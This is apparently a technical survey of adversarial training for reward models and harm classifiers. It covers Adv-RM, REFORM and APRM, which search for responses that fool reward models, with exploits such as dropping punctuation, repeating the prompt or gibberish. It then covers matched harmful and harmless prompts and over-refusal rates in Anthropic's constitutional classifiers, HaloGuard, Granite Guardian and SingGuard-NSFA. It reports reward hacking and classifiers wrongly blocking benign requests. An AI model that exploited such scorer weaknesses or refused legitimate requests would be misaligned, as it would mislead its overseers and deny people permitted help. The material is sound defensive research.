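Pathmanathan and Huang rewrite responses from only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. This is the reverse of hard negative mining, since the reward model already ranks these pairs correctly by the widest gaps. They chose these pairs because of earlier evidence that low-loss pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The choice may also help REFORM find serious scoring errors, since only a serious error can reverse a ranking with a wide gap. REFORM keeps a rewritten response only if it causes such a reversal, so a new bad response has to outscore the original good one, and a new good response has to score below the original bad one.

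The developers add the new pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, grew from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly 10%, or two rewritten responses per selected pair. That would mean the filter removed nothing, but Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search didn't always find overrated bad responses, so the totals may come from before the filtering. The search found more of these responses when it could choose from ten or more tokens, but the text became less readable.

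Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness by altering the preferred responses in the test pairs in four ways. They added padding, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful words and misspelled harmful words. On average, these changes lowered accuracy less for REFORM's reward models than for ordinary ones, and they put the average improvement in robustness at 35–45% across different models. Capitalisation was the exception, with slightly worse results than before. This is surprising because the search had found capitalised refusals among the failures.

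With REFORM, accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each test had 512 pairs, so the differences amount to about three and nine pairs and could be chance. To save computation, the developers also tried fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, but accuracy on BeaverTails then fell to 51.51%, which is close to guessing.

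The method's weak point is that it can mislabel responses. A policy trained on swapped preferences writes mostly bad responses, but steering it towards high scores favours any good ones it writes. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judge whether rewritten responses were still good or bad as intended. They used these judgements to evaluate the search, but not to remove responses that failed the check from the training data.

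### Searching for disagreement between two reward models

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses a second reward model as its source of information about quality. They rescale both models' scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The generator starts as an ordinary chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

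Here $R_1$ is the target, $R_2$ is the other reward model, and $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below this average always gets a lower reward than one above it. The paper's appendix lists $C$ as −25, which only works if the formula adds $C$. The generator can increase its reward only by raising the target's score until the response is above the average, and then it gains most by lowering the other model's score.

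The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. To see why it needs to be large, suppose one response scores 4 with the target and 1 with the other model, while a second scores 0.5 and −2. The first has the larger difference, but it is probably good, since both models score it well above average. With $\lambda=10$, the first gets a reward of −6 and the second gets 20.5. The generator therefore learns to write responses that the target scores above average and the other model scores very low.

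The developers then filter the generator's responses, keeping one only if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary samples. Each remaining response becomes the negative in a new pair, and the preferred response is an ordinary answer that the target scores above its own average.

These labels depend on the assumption that disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a synthetic set-up, where a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the "true" scores. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary samples and −0.70 among the generator's responses. Disagreement is thus a reasonable label for extreme cases but not for ordinary ones, which supports using a strict filter.

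In the same setup, they removed parts of the method one at a time. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the response above average but its true score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

| Version of Adv-RM | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 92.9% |
| Without the filter | 73.3% |
| With equal weights for the two reward models | 16.4% |
| Without the threshold $T(x)$ | 0% |

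Without the threshold, the generator can get a high reward by writing nonsense that both models score low. Such a response is bad, but the target already ranks it correctly, so it is an easy negative.

### What the generator found

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. Four annotators compared the generated responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the share of cases in which the annotators disagreed with the reward model's preference for the generated response.

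| Target | What it overrated | Adv-RM | Synonym swaps | Over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nonsense in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The over-trained policy came from running ordinary RLHF for three times as long as was best for quality, which should have produced plenty of reward hacking. In the synthetic experiments, however, such policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Automatically treating a hacked policy's high-scoring answers as negatives would therefore mislabel many of them.

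Language models were unreliable substitutes for the annotators. For the 70-billion-parameter target, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 3 405B only 24%. A developer who used Llama 3 405B to check the negatives would have discarded most of the genuine ones.

The attacks also transferred poorly between reward models, with some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. Negatives that expose one reward model's errors may therefore be easy for another, which is a strong reason to generate them against the model that needs repair.

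Other search methods have found further failures. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, a language model proposes descriptions of possible biases and refines them over several rounds. This method showed that Skywork-V2-8B often favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Such descriptions are easier for a person to check than a large set of responses, but developers still have to turn them into training pairs. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce unreadable text that eventually outscored GPT-5's reference answers every time. A generator that starts from fluent text may never reach such failures.

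### Repairing the reward model with Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on reward models with 8 billion parameters, not on the three large models. They added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked and they stopped.

Adv-RM mainly made training more stable. With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM, which adds answers borrowed from other prompts, was a strong baseline but less stable. In the synthetic experiments, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly. Adv-RM would therefore mostly help developers who can't tell exactly when to stop RLHF, by giving them a much larger margin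 for error.

The average RewardBench score rose only from 83.29 to 83.99. Scores rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat questions and 1.3 on reasoning, but fell by 1.1 on ordinary chat and 0.3 on safety. The developers had used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so this isn't an independent test. RewardBench also measures accuracy on fixed pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test was not necessarily the best one for training a policy.

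In the synthetic experiments, adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policies, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the generator's responses aren't very diverse. This seems plausible, since reinforcement learning makes the generator repeat a trick that earns a high reward, such as leaving out punctuation, and more examples of the same trick add little information.

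*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar limit when it combined several adversarial training methods at medium and high strength. A language model judge preferred policies trained against the resulting reward models to those trained against an ordinary one, but showed no significant preference between the two strengths. The high-strength reward model also had a worse loss on held-out data than both the medium-strength model and the ordinary one.

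Adv-RM also takes a lot of compute. Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, of which 32 were for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for the generator and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

Even then, Adv-RM can't find a bad response that both reward models overrate. A related problem is that RLHF doesn't correct a policy for writing something unsafe if its reward model fails to penalise it. *ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, searches for these joint failures by combining topics, personas, tactics and goals into adversarial prompts, then writing a safe and a malicious response to each.

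### Training the generator and the scorer together

Adv-RM finishes training a generator before it updates the reward model. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, switch between the two after every five updates. In their method, APRM, the generator takes a correct step from a worked solution to a mathematics problem and rewrites it to make it wrong. A process reward model then labels the step correct or incorrect. Both start from the same 8-billion-parameter model and learn by reinforcement learning with these payoffs:

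| Rewritten step | Process reward model's label | Generator's payoff | Process reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever its rewritten step is still correct, which discourages mislabelled negatives. It is rewarded for a wrong step only if the process reward model accepts that step. As the process reward model improves, it stops accepting simple mistakes, so the generator has to make subtler ones.

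Juneja and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a die that has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After a roll, all the odd numbers double if the result was odd, and all the even numbers halve if it was even. The question is how likely a 2 is on the next roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. Later it misread the rule and doubled every number. Near the end it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 in both cases, 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two without weighting them and got 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones.

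A program checks whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original. The new step must first be similar to the original but not identical. For example, its length must be between half and twice the original's, and the edit distance must be at most 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then looks for different algebra, different numerical values, illegal operations such as division by zero, mismatched units, and theorems used without their conditions. This is a stronger source of labels than a second reward model, but it needs a correct solution for every training problem. It isn't clear how strictly the developers applied these checks. The last die example is nearly twice as long as the correct step shown with it, so it exceeds the edit-distance limit, although it may have been rewritten from a different step.

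Half of the process reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the other half are negatives from the current generator and earlier versions of it. Replaying old negatives should stop the reward model from forgetting how to catch old mistakes, which the generator could otherwise start using again. Juneja and colleagues did not test the method without replay, so how much replay helps is unknown.

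### Keeping the training stable

Two models that train against each other can cycle instead of improving. Juneja and colleagues penalise the models for moving away from their starting versions and add an entropy bonus, which rewards each model for varied outputs. They also dampen oscillations with an optimiser that takes the previous gradient into account.

The test of these parts used GPT-OSS-20B to write the solutions and APRM's process reward model to guide it. The complete method averaged 84.7% on three benchmarks. Removing the entropy bonus lowered this to 80.4%, removing the special optimiser to 78.7%, and removing both to 77.9%. ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on a fixed set of automatically labelled steps, averaged 81.3% on the same benchmarks. Adaptive negatives therefore did better than a good fixed dataset only when both stabilising measures were in place.

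These experiments are more convincing than the paper's proof that training converges to an equilibrium, at which neither model could gain by changing alone. The paper infers convergence from each model's objective being strongly concave in its own strategy, but that isn't sufficient when the two objectives are not exact opposites. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $2xy-x^2/2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise $2xy-y^2/2$. Both objectives meet the condition, but if the players start at $x=y=1$ and follow their gradients, both numbers grow without limit. The paper does acknowledge that even if an equilibrium between strategies exists, training a neural network may not find it.

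The paper also proves that the generator never gives any type of output zero probability. This guarantee is weak, because the probability can still be negligible. With the coefficients in the experiments, an ideal generator would be $e^{50}$ (about $5\times10^{21}$) times as likely to produce a step that always succeeds as an equally natural one that never does. The entropy bonus clearly helped in practice, but it can't guarantee useful variety.

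### What APRM improved

In the main experiments, a language model called the solver generates up to five versions of each step, and the process reward model guides the choice between them. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, recomputed from the individual scores because several of the paper's printed averages are wrong.

| Solver | ReST-MCTS | Static hard negatives | APRM |
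|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | not tested | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9% | 76.2% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0% | not tested | 52.9% |

APRM's average advantage over ReST-MCTS is 2.3 percentage points, not the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues state. The largest error is in the average for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B, which the paper gives as 72.6% instead of 79.9%. This error also undermines the paper's conclusion that process reward models trained on fixed data can become a handicap for larger solvers. The paper based that conclusion on ReST-MCTS scoring 7.6 points below Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning. With the correct averages, ReST-MCTS is about two points ahead.

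APRM's gains came on problems unlike its training data. It scored on average 0.9 points below ReST-MCTS on MATH500, which resembles that data, but 5.2 points above it on OlympiadBench. It also did 1.2 to 1.7 points better on SciBench, a set of university science problems, although it was trained only on mathematics. This pattern fits the idea that training on a varied supply of mistakes generalizes better than training on a fixed set.

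Some simpler methods came close to APRM or beat it. When Gemma-3-27B judged its own steps, with no trained reward model, it averaged 80.7%, about one point below APRM. On SciBench, Gemma-3-12B scored higher with Tree of Thoughts (47.6%) than with APRM (43.2%).

APRM had a clearer advantage as a training signal. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning and tested it on the same five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 49.8% when rewarded only for correct final answers, 52.5% with ReST-MCTS as an additional reward and 56.9% with APRM. Robustness should matter more here than when the scorer only chooses between a few samples, because a policy in training can exploit the scorer's errors.

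APRM's process reward model still missed some kinds of error, notably theorems used without checking their conditions. It accepted one solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. It also accepted one that applied Jensen's inequality for concave functions to a function that is concave on only part of the relevant range.

Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator was too small to produce such errors. They found that enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the process reward model, which supports this. The checking program may also have failed to detect the errors. It is supposed to check a theorem's conditions, but the paper doesn't explain how. If it marked an invalid use of a theorem as correct, the generator would lose a point for the kind of mistake missing from the training data.

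### Using the policy itself as the generator

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy being trained to supply the negatives, instead of a separate generator. A second model, the discriminator, judges short slices of each solution. The policy receives rewards for correct final answers and for slices that the discriminator approves. The discriminator receives rewards for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference solutions and for giving higher scores to slices from solutions with correct answers.

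This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 54.0% to 61.3%. The baseline is the starting model, so ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers could account for part of the gain.

The negatives always match the policy's current output, but many are mislabelled because the reward for distinguishing the two sources treats every slice from the policy as a negative, even when its reasoning is sound. The reward based on final answers counteracts this, but it can't identify which slice of a failed solution contains the mistake.

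### Whether negatives need to adapt to the current model

There is good evidence that negatives should target the reward model's own errors. Adv-RM's attacks rarely transferred from one reward model to another. In REFORM's experiments, general instructions to a language model and random changes could find overrated bad responses but not underrated good ones. REFORM's reward models were more robust on average than RRM's, although RRM made the dataset eight times as large and REFORM added only about 10%.

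It is less certain that the negatives have to keep changing. In a direct comparison, APRM beat static hard negatives by 3.3 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 5.6 with Gemma-3-27B. But the static hard negatives also did worse than ReST-MCTS, so they may have been poor examples, and the paper gives little detail about their source. None of these studies ran the ideal test, which would freeze APRM's generator at an early stage, use it to produce the same number of negatives, and compare the resulting process reward models.

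Juneja and colleagues also compared APRM with a version of Adv-RM that they adapted to score individual steps. It averaged 76.1% with GPT-OSS-120B but only 59.9% with Gemma-3-27B, far below the 80.7% that Gemma-3-27B reached by judging itself. The adapted version used different training data and a different loss from APRM, and it was used outside the setting its developers had tuned it for, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether training in separate rounds is worse than training both models together. Bukharin and colleagues found that a second round helped and that further rounds added almost nothing, so a few updates may be enough once a generator can find no more errors.

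Closer coupling also makes label errors more dangerous, because the generator can learn to exploit them. Adv-RM's generator earns a high reward not only for bad answers but also for good answers that the second reward model underrates. In APRM, suppose a step calculates the area of a rectangle and the generator replaces it with a correct calculation of the perimeter. The numbers differ, so the checking program may label the new step wrong. If the process reward model accepts such steps 95% of the time, they earn the generator an average of 0.95 points. Real mistakes that the process reward model catches 90% of the time earn an average of only 0.1. The generator would then learn to write correct steps that the program mislabels, and the process reward model would learn to reject them.

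## Matched harmful and harmless prompts for harm classifiers

The hard negatives of a harm classifier are benign lookalikes, harmless prompts that share the topic and words of harmful ones. Developers usually have language models write them, and often match each one to a harmful prompt on the same subject. For example:

- Harmful: "Which accelerant should I use to burn down my neighbour's garage?"
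- Harmless: "How do investigators work out which accelerant somebody used to burn down a garage?"

Both prompts are about arson and share most of their unusual words. They differ in what the user wants to do.

### The keyword shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary chat messages. The word "accelerant" appears in 50 of the harmful prompts and in one chat message, so a prompt containing it is harmful 98% of the time (50 out of 51). A classifier can reach a low loss by learning a list of such words, without learning anything about what users want. When deployed, that classifier will block a fire investigator who asks about accelerants.

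Adding another 50 chat messages about recipes would leave the share of prompts containing "accelerant" that are harmful at 98%. Adding 50 matched harmless prompts that contain the word would lower it to just under 50% (50 out of 101). The word would no longer predict the label, so the classifier could lower its loss only by using the rest of the prompt.

This idea comes from earlier work on language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues edited documents to reverse their labels, which is an example of counterfactually augmented data. In the same year, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, Gardner and colleagues made similar changes to test examples and called the results contrast sets. An ordinary test set can hide a classifier's shortcut because the shortcut often works there too, but it fails on a contrast set. A classifier that looks only at the words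 shared by a harmful prompt and its harmless match gives both the same score, so it always classifies exactly one of them correctly.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues call their written list of forbidden and permitted content a "constitution". For a classifier that detects help with chemical weapons, producing the training data takes five steps:

1. The developers write the two lists. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on the forbidden list, and explaining school chemistry is on the permitted one.
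2. A language model without safety training writes prompts for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals, since even a model without safety training sometimes refuses.
4. The developers vary the wording of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
5. They add harmless prompts and answers from a fixed pool collected by contractors.

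Some items on the permitted list reuse words from the forbidden list, though the two lists don't produce strictly matched pairs. For example, the forbidden list includes release systems for weapons, and the permitted list includes release systems for computer programs. The permitted list also covers harmless chemistry, everyday subjects such as gardening, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam. Phishing counts as a negative because this classifier only has to detect chemical weapons.

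Sharma and colleagues tested the permitted list by training classifiers without the data generated from it but with the contractors' pool. They report that including the list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, but don't specify whether this is a relative gain or percentage points.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms within a limit. If the limit is 5% and the classifier scores 5% of harmless prompts above 0.9, the threshold has to be 0.9, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through. If training on better harmless examples lowers those scores so that only 5% are above 0.5, the threshold can drop to 0.5 and the classifier catches the attack.

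In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed one of the three groups of permitted content at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks outputs, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Chemistry lookalikes, unrelated harmless subjects and other kinds of harm were therefore all useful. Each removal also made the training set smaller and raised the share of harmful examples. Sharma and colleagues don't report replacing the removed examples with other harmless ones, so part of the effect may come from having less data.

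For their prototype, they also used a language model to generate new attacks and matching harmless prompts. They left this data out of the improved classifiers because the "benign" prompts resembled the forbidden categories so closely that they added noise. Harmless lookalikes can still help when their labels are clear. For example, a question about fire investigation shares words with a request for help with arson but is clearly harmless. A prompt that is close in meaning as well as in words may have no clear label.

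The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far more than the improved classifiers. The changes included a fuller permitted list, new thresholds and more training data. False alarms remained more common in chemistry. The improved classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry questions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They also wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much more advanced test.

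Larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer of these exam questions at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the small classifiers weren't capable enough at chemistry. If so, adding more lookalikes would have helped only up to a point.

### Changes to Anthropic's training data in 2026

The first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes experiments for the successor system with linear probes, which are very small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. The developers trained the probes on the same data as the larger classifiers, but replaced the original "harmful" and "harmless" labels with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4.

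Such soft labels matter most near the boundary. Suppose a probe gives a borderline prompt a harm probability of 0.6. If the pipeline labelled the prompt harmless (0), its training weight is 0.6, the distance between the probability and the label. A soft label of 0.5 from the larger classifier reduces that weight to 0.1. Doubtful labels therefore do less damage, but the probe also learns the larger classifier's confident mistakes.

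Anthropic changed both the examples and the rules for the August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier. Sharma and colleagues had tried something similar in early experiments. They identified harmless subjects that one version of the classifier often blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false alarms.

### HaloGuard's harmless twins

HaloGuard, which the company Astroware released in July 2026, applies Anthropic's approach to many more kinds of harm. Of its 46 policies, 29 cover dangers and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as cooking and programming. The developers divided the policies into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they listed the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most likely to resemble it. For arson, these requests include ones about forensic science, fire science education and lighting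 campfires.

In *HaloGuard 1.0*, each harmful subcategory must have a harmless counterpart, and the program that builds the dataset reports an error if one is missing. Individual prompts don't need a counterpart. The pool of generated prompts contained at least 623,336 records, of which 231,231 belonged to a pair.

A language model writes each harmful prompt together with its harmless twin, using a real prompt as a guide to style. The real prompts come from public safety datasets and chatbot conversations, and are meant to stop the classifier from learning the style of generated text, which tends to be cleaner and more uniform than what users type. The twin approaches the subject from one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, journalism and forensics. Its description also names four to six real references, such as laws, court cases or organisations. An automated search corrected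 errors in about 3% of these references.

The developers also had to balance features other than vocabulary. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both sides of each pair. They also applied disguises such as role-play and unusual encodings to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone wouldn't reveal the label.

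Matched prompts can also create new shortcuts. If the harmless prompts often mention laws and official agencies, a classifier could learn to treat such references as signs of safety, and an attacker could exploit this by adding them to a harmful prompt. HaloGuard's training data includes harmful prompts with false claims of authority or educational pretexts, which should make this shortcut less reliable, but its developers don't report testing for the shortcut directly.

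### HaloGuard's results

Two measures are common in tests of harm classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Astroware reports that its smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks. It raises false alarms on 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. The best competitor in the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0%. The larger HaloGuard model, with 4 billion parameters, averages about 92%, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives this model's false-alarm rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

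These results don't show how much the twins contributed, because the developers never trained the same model without them. The competitors differ from HaloGuard in their starting models and the rest of their training data. HaloGuard's biggest leads were also on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and the prompts that guided its writing style included training data from those two sources. Its training data did not include the test prompts, but training on text in a similar style may have helped.

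In the developers' internal multilingual evaluation, the smaller model's false-alarm rate was 22.1% in English, about five times the benchmark average. It missed only 0.3% of harmful English prompts, so it flagged prompts far more readily on this test. False alarms reached 62.7% for Southeast Asian languages and 68.5% for Indic languages such as Hindi. The developers attribute this to limited training coverage. But about 71% of their Indic training prompts were harmless, and most of those were lookalikes, so a large share of translated lookalikes was evidently not enough to place the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

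### Disputed benchmark labels

Some of HaloGuard's apparent mistakes were errors in the benchmark labels. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases from its English tests in which the classifier disagreed with the label. It judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided.

Almost all the benchmark errors were harmless prompts labeled as harmful. The review found that 77% of the apparently harmful prompts HaloGuard had missed were in fact harmless. One asked for a joke about men, and another for a plan for world domination. Only 3% of the apparent false alarms were actually harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

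The examples are convincing, but the corrected figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. The reviewers judged each prompt by HaloGuard's own rules, which were also used to produce its training data. They also reviewed only the prompts where HaloGuard disagreed with the benchmark's label. If a benchmark wrongly labelled a joke harmful and HaloGuard flagged it too, the case still counted as a success. Astroware calls its corrected figures conservative because the reviewers didn't get to every disagreement, but a fair correction would also require reviewing a sample of the agreements.

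### Lookalikes without partners in Granite Guardian

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) describes an earlier set of classifiers from IBM. To create lookalike prompts, the developers gave two language models examples from ten categories of XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark, and asked for similar ones. The categories included words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. One example in the instructions is a question about how to smash a ball in tennis.

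They generated the harmful prompts separately, from a different list of categories, so the tennis question has no matching harmful prompt about tennis. A classifier can label it correctly just by detecting that the subject is sport. Detecting the subject probably helps less with the fire investigator's question, which has the same subject as the harmful one.

IBM's developers also used a form of hard example mining. They trained a classifier on data from human annotators, then ran it on new prompts and responses and selected 1,000 cases in which it was least certain. It had labelled 400 of these harmful and 600 harmless. Three people then labelled each case independently. This is expensive, but it provides human labels where an automatic labeller is most likely to be wrong.

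Padhi and colleagues at IBM got better results by starting from a chat model that had already had safety training. Sharma and colleagues found the opposite and started from a model without it. They suggest that safety training can make a model treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, even though their rules cover only chemical weapons. IBM's definition of harm was much broader, so its classifier had less to unlearn. Harmless lookalikes may therefore matter more when a classifier's rules are narrow.

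### Pairs from 74 models in SingGuard-NSFA

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, describes classifiers that protect AI agents from threats such as hidden instructions and attempts to steal passwords. It uses matched pairs written by 74 openly available language models. Each model receives definitions of 185 kinds of risk and writes a risky example and a similar harmless one. Using so many models makes it harder for the classifiers to rely on the writing habits of any one of them.

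Other language models check the labels before training. The developers then delete near-duplicates within the risky examples and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups, because that would remove the most closely matched pairs.

Each type of risk has its own small classifier, which trains on at most three negatives for every positive. If there are $P$ positives and $H$ matched lookalikes, with $H$ limited to at most $P$, the space left for other negatives is

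$$3P-H$$

The remaining room for negatives is split equally between ordinary harmless examples and attacks of other types. The prompt injection classifier, for example, has 106,265 positives and 88,400 lookalikes, which leaves room for 230,395 other negatives, or about 115,197 of each kind. The developers used the full share of ordinary examples but only 99,724 attacks of other types.

The largest SingGuard-NSFA model has an F1 of 96.95% on the developers' own test of user prompts and 91.29% on prompts adapted from five public datasets. The false alarm rates differ much more. The model's precision, recall and prompt counts imply that it flags about 4% of the harmless prompts in the first test and 33% in the second. Seven language models labelled the public prompts by majority vote, and the harmless ones come from datasets about attacks, so some of their labels are debatable. Even so, harmless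 lookalikes from the developers' own pipeline appear to be much easier for the classifier than those from other sources.

As with HaloGuard, no experiment isolates the effect of the matched negatives. The developers compared two ways of generating the data, one from the risk definitions alone and the other seeded with earlier examples. Combining both usually worked best, but the differences were mostly within two points.

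### How much ordinary data to include

Harmless lookalikes can't replace ordinary harmless prompts. A classifier trained only on requests for help with arson and questions about fire investigation could give almost any score to a prompt about holiday plans or a broken spreadsheet. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that training data with too few ordinary prompts teaches a classifier to treat unfamiliar requests as unsafe. Tests that contain only harmful prompts won't detect this problem.

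Ordinary prompts also make up most of the traffic. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless prompts, of which 100 are lookalikes. If the classifier flags 20% of the lookalikes and 1% of the rest, it raises 20 false alarms on lookalikes and 99 on ordinary prompts. Halving the error rate on lookalikes would prevent 10 false alarms, and halving it on ordinary prompts would prevent about 50. Reducing errors on lookalikes matters more to people who ask about sensitive subjects for work, because the classifier would otherwise block them repeatedly.

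Developers have chosen very different mixtures. The table shows the composition of the negatives for HaloGuard and for three of SingGuard-NSFA's classifiers.

| Classifier | Lookalikes | Ordinary harmless examples | Attacks of other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard | 74% | 26% | none |
| SingGuard-NSFA, prompt injection | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| SingGuard-NSFA, malicious code | 11% | 49% | 40% |
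| SingGuard-NSFA, hazardous responses | 68% | 29% | 4% |

Only a classifier that detects a single risk treats attacks of other types as negatives. HaloGuard covers many risks, so it has to flag all of these attacks. Some differences between SingGuard-NSFA's classifiers reflect how many examples of each kind were available.

Neither developer reports comparing classifiers that differ only in their training mixture, so there is no good evidence for an ideal proportion. Too much harmless data did weaken an early version of HaloGuard, which began to miss more harmful prompts in English when harmless translations grew to about two thirds of its training pool. Its developers then limited the number of translations and set fixed targets for the shares of harmful prompts, lookalikes and ordinary prompts.

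### What over-refusal tests can hide

OR-Bench, like XSTest, tests whether a model rejects harmless prompts that look dangerous. Sharma and colleagues used it to set their classifiers' thresholds. They allowed the classifiers to raise the false-alarm rate by at most 5 percentage points on OR-Bench and 0.5 points on longer, ordinary conversations from WildChat.

Scores on XSTest are less informative for classifiers whose training data imitates it. Granite Guardian's lookalikes follow XSTest's categories, and HaloGuard's style guides include prompts from XSTest. Such training data doesn't guarantee an advantage on the test, though. On a version where classifiers check chatbot responses for harm, the larger Granite Guardian model scored an F1 of 84.9% in 2024, compared with 90.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 2.

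A more basic problem is that a classifier that never flags anything has a perfect false-alarm rate. Two later versions of Granite Guardian show that a large drop in false alarms can hide a large increase in missed harm. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports both versions' precision and recall on its test of 29,474 risky and 33,957 harmless prompts, which is enough to calculate the number of errors.

| | Granite Guardian 3.2 | Granite Guardian 4.1 |
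|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80.10% | 97.35% |
| Recall | 78.94% | 61.49% |
| False alarms | 5,780 (17.0%) | 493 (1.5%) |
| Missed risky prompts | 6,207 (21.1%) | 11,350 (38.5%) |
| Overall accuracy | 81.1% | 81.3% |

Version 4.1 looks about twelve times better on the harmless prompts alone, and its overall accuracy is slightly higher, but it misses nearly twice as many risky prompts. Neither version was built mainly for threats to AI agents, so the figures don't measure how well either version detects the harms it was designed for.

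The increase in missed harmful prompts is even harder to notice in realistic traffic, where harmful prompts are rare. If 100 prompts in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, version 3.2 would make about 1,700 mistakes and version 4.1 about 180. Total mistakes would fall by almost 90%, but missed harmful prompts would rise from 21 to about 39.

Fixing one error rate and comparing the other is fairer. Padhi and colleagues did this for the 2024 models. At a threshold that gave false alarms on about 10% of harmless examples, the larger Granite Guardian model caught 68% of the harmful ones.

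## Repeated attack and retraining of harm classifiers

Developers write matched prompts before training, so they have to guess which mistakes the classifier will make. They can instead train a classifier, find its actual mistakes, retrain on them and repeat, as was done with the early face detectors. For harm classifiers, people or a generator write new examples to fool the current version, and a person or another model has to check each label. This loop can find both hard negatives and hard positives.

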